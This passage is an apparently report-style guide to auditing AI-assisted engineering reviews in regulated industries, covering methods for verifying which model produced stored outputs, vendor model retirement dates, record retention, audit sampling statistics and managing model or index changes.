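*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check stored outputs. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model, using the same seed for the random sampling. At each position, the software works out which token the model would have chosen and measures how far the recorded token scores below it. Rounding differences cause a few mismatches, but more than 98 percent of tokens normally agree. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a heavily compressed version of a model from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and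 1 is perfect). Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, so an auditor may have to pool several records instead of clearing each one separately.

This test requires the model's weights, the seed and the provider's method of sampling tokens. A company can use it on an open model, and a provider can use it on its own traffic, but a customer can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

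The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also requires the weights, but not the seed. It measures how improbable each of 200 answers is under the model that the provider claims to run. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift before counting the answers that still look out of place. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with another model's, the test detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

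One of the test's failures matters for certification because an auditor might want to find an old version left running by mistake. When long answers from one deployment of the claimed model's immediate predecessor were substituted, the test detected the swap at most 7 percent of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

When the weights are secret, a customer can test the live service to check which model it is running. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked 165 models for things like a random number from 1 to 100. Models don't answer such questions randomly, and each favours different answers, so the pattern of answers can identify the model. With the full set of questions, the equal error rate was 7.3 percent, meaning that the test rejected the right model 7.3 percent of the time and accepted a wrong one at the same rate. A company that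 tested a service every week could therefore expect about four false alarms a year, even if the service always ran the right model.

Bruckner's test needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so a company can use it to check a reseller against the model's developer but not to check the developer. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning can't be switched off, including some that a company might want to use for reviews. The test identifies only the model currently running, so the company has to run it at the time of the review and store the result.

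In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that for 2,000 tokens from a fairly small model, the preparation would take about 23 days and the proof another 18. For now, an auditor checking a stored answer from a closed model mostly relies on the provider's word for which model wrote it.

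### How long records and models last

Section 50.59 requires nuclear operators to keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, which can be decades later, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years. American drug makers must keep a batch's records for at least one year after the batch expires. In the EU, the period is one year after expiry or five years after the Qualified Person certifies the batch, whichever is longer. For tablets with a three-year shelf life, this means roughly four years in the United States and five in Europe. Aircraft software has no single retention period, but developers who reuse programs approved under the 1982 standard may need records about 40 years old.

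Vendors retire commercial models much sooner. The table uses retirement notices from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The planned date for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available | What happens to a later request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | It fails |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | It fails |
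| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months | It fails |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 9 weeks | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |

These dates apply to the developers' own services, and some cloud companies that host the same models set their own dates. Fox tested Claude Opus 4.1 on a nuclear screening question, and by August readers could no longer repeat that test on Anthropic's service.

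Google's automatic rerouting is more dangerous for an audit than a shutdown, because the replay appears to work. An auditor who sends a stored prompt to Gemini 3.7 Flash gets an answer from a different model and may blame the original reviewer for the difference. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores a custom temperature instead of rejecting the request, so the auditor gets no warning that the setting was not applied.

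OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised versions, but may give only two weeks for previews. It announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 just three months ahead, so a company shouldn't count on the full six.

A retired model may still be recoverable. In its commitments on deprecation, Anthropic says it will preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and that it could make them available again, though it hasn't promised to. The Decoder reports that Anthropic exempted Claude Opus 3 from full shutdown but made no similar commitment for later models. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. A company that needs continued access to a model should get it into the contract before the first review.

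That leaves a company with these options:

| Option | What an auditor can do later | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | Run the same model again | The company needs a model it can download and a machine that still runs it |
| Keep every input and output | Follow each step and check it against the documents | The auditor can't try a new input on the old model |
| Have people redo the judgement | Reach a fresh conclusion from the evidence | It takes expert time, and the evidence must be complete |

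Storing a model's weights is much easier than keeping a compatible machine working for 40 years. A model with 235 billion weights takes up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Most companies should keep every input and output, and write records that let people redo the judgement without the model. Keeping the model's weights is worthwhile mainly when it filters or decides, because then there is no engineer's reasoning to consult. A nuclear operator should assume that people will have to redo any judgement questioned late in the plant's life.

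### Auditing a sample

An auditor can't redo thousands of decisions, so the audit starts with a sample.

1. Draw the sample at random from a complete list of decisions. The auditor should choose the random numbers after the company has deposited its latest hash outside, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen records. The list itself needs checking too. In a software project, for example, every approved requirement should have a decision record.
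2. Check that each record is complete, that its files match their hashes and that its signatures are valid.
3. Rerun the rule checks with the recorded script and inputs.
4. Replay the model step, if the model is still available, and compare the verdict and reasons with the stored ones.
5. Have a competent person who took no part in the decision judge it afresh, without seeing the original verdict, the model's output or the replay.

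The person in the last step needs the full documents as well as the passages in the record. In the low-fuel review, someone who saw only the retrieved passages might repeat the model's mistake and seem to confirm its judgement.

How large should the sample be? If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, each random draw has a 98 percent chance of picking a sound one. The chance that 149 draws include at least one wrong decision is

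1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

This is the rule of three from an earlier section in another form, since 3 divided by 0.02 is 150. The number grows quickly for rarer errors:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The auditor also has to recognise the error. If the fresh judgement catches only 80 percent of wrong decisions, a sample of 149 has a 91 percent chance of exposing one, and the auditor needs a sample of 186 to raise that chance to 95 percent. At ten minutes each, 149 fresh judgements take about 25 hours.

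If an auditor checks 149 of a company's 10,000 decisions and finds no errors, that result is still compatible with nearly 200 wrong decisions overall. The sample also provides little evidence about small groups of decisions. If only 5 percent of the decisions concern the most critical software, the sample will include about seven of them, and finding no errors in those seven can't rule out an error rate of about a third in that group. The auditor should sample those decisions separately or check them all.

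Finding errors in a sample doesn't show exactly how many there are in total either. If three of the 149 decisions are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 5.8 percent. Among 10,000 decisions, that is about 40 to 580 mistakes, so correcting only the three would leave nearly all of them in place.

### What a mismatch means

| What the auditor finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
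|---|---|---|
| A file or entry doesn't match its hash | Somebody changed it, or the storage failed | Recover a copy that matches the outside hash, and find out who had access |
| A field is empty | One person forgot it, or the software never stored it | Search for the same gap elsewhere, and redo the judgement if evidence is missing |
| A rule check gives a new result | The script, its inputs or the stored result is wrong | Investigate every case, and list all the decisions that used the same script |
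| The replay has new wording but the same verdict | Ordinary variation | Note it |
| The replay has a new verdict | Ordinary variation, or a change in the model or its settings | Compare the number of such cases with the flip rate measured earlier |
| The fresh judgement differs | An error by either person, or a fair difference of opinion | Have a third expert compare the reasons and the evidence |

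A single rule check that gives a different result when rerun deserves more attention than a single replay that reverses a verdict, because rule checks should never vary, whereas a flip rate of 2 percent implies about three reversed verdicts in 149 replays. The decision also still stands after a reversed verdict if the engineer who signed it had their own reasons for it.

When the fresh judgement differs, the auditor needs to know how often the company's engineers disagree without a model. If they normally differ on 5 percent of cases, the auditor should expect about seven disagreements in 149. The third expert should therefore look at why the two differ. Missing a page is an error, but if both weighed the same evidence differently, the criterion may need rewriting.

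The most worrying result is when a replay matches the original decision exactly but a fresh judgement shows that the verdict was wrong. The mistake is then repeatable, and the model has probably made it in similar files too. In that case, the auditor should stop sampling at random and look for other decisions affected by the same cause.

### Changing the model, prompt or index

Model lifetimes range from 8 weeks to 16 months, so a company will replace its model many times during one aircraft programme. It will change its prompts and document index even more often. Ojewale and colleagues recommend versioning prompts, retrieval indexes and policies so that each change has a date and a responsible person.

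Before a change takes effect, the team should run the old and new versions on the reference set several times each and compare the results case by case. OpenAI advises its customers to compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. Safety reviewers also need to know which verdicts changed and in which direction.

Take the reference set from an earlier section, with 60 defective requirements and 240 sound ones. The old model gets 270 of the 300 right, or 90 percent. The new one gets 285 right, or 95 percent, and a manager who sees only those figures would approve it. The comparison by case looks like this:

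| | Both right | Only the old model right | Only the new model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective (60) | 48 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound (240) | 214 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on sound requirements, where false alarms fall from 24 to 6, which saves the engineers time. Missed defects rise from 6 to 9, because the new model catches 3 defects that the old one missed but misses 6 that the old one caught.

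A six-to-three split is weak evidence that the new model is worse at finding defects. If the two models were equally good, nine changed verdicts would split six to three or more unevenly about half the time. So the team should read the six cases. If five of them are requirements that ignore a phase of flight, as the low-fuel requirement ignored climb, that is unlikely to be chance. The team can then write 30 new cases of that type to find out how often the new model misses them.

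If the weakness is real, the team could keep the old model until its retirement date, or have an engineer check every requirement for missing phases. It could also run both models and send a requirement to an engineer if either rejects it. On this reference set, that would cut the misses to three and raise the false alarms to 26, but it works only until the old model is retired. A team that has no reference set when the retirement notice arrives will struggle to build one in time.

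When the document index changes, the team can start by rerunning the stored searches on the new index and comparing the results with the original passages. This takes less computation than rerunning the model. If a search returns the same passages in the same order, the model receives the same input and the team needn't run it again. The searches with different results show what the new index has changed.

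Some changes happen without anyone at the company choosing them, as with Google's rerouting. If the service reports which model answered, the review software should compare that name with the approved one for every answer and stop if they differ.

### Deciding which past decisions to reopen

The company should reopen a decision when it learns of a fault that could have affected the signed conclusion. A new model's output will differ from some old decisions, but that alone is no reason to reopen them all. Better records reduce the number of decisions the company has to reread.

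In the low-fuel review, the engineer reported that the search had missed page 38. Suppose the company finds that its October index, which it used for 1,000 decisions, left out several pages of the performance manual. According to its records, 140 of those decisions relied on the manual. In 90 of the 140, the engineer had opened the missing pages independently or had rejected the requirement for other reasons. That leaves 50 approvals that may rest on incomplete evidence. At ten minutes each, rereading them takes a little over eight hours. Without a record of the index version and the retrieved passages, the company would have to reread all 1,000 decisions, which would take about 167 hours.

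A company can also use a better model to look for old mistakes that nobody suspects. Suppose ten of the 1,000 approved requirements are defective. At the rates in the table above, the new model would flag eight or nine of them, along with about 25 sound ones. An engineer would read roughly 33 requirements and find a real defect in about one in four, which is a good use of a day. The true yield would probably be lower, because people and the old model have already missed these defects, and the new model may also be more likely to miss them.

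Reviewers should first reopen the approvals that could do the most harm, particularly where the product is already in use and the engineer agreed with the model without citing any evidence. The result goes into a new record linked to the old one. Nobody should correct the old entry, because that would break the hash chain and hide what the first reviewer knew.

The second reviewer has to decide whether the approval is safe today, using everything now known. Whether the first reviewer acted properly depends on the procedure and evidence available at the time. The aircraft may need a change even if the first reviewer did nothing wrong.
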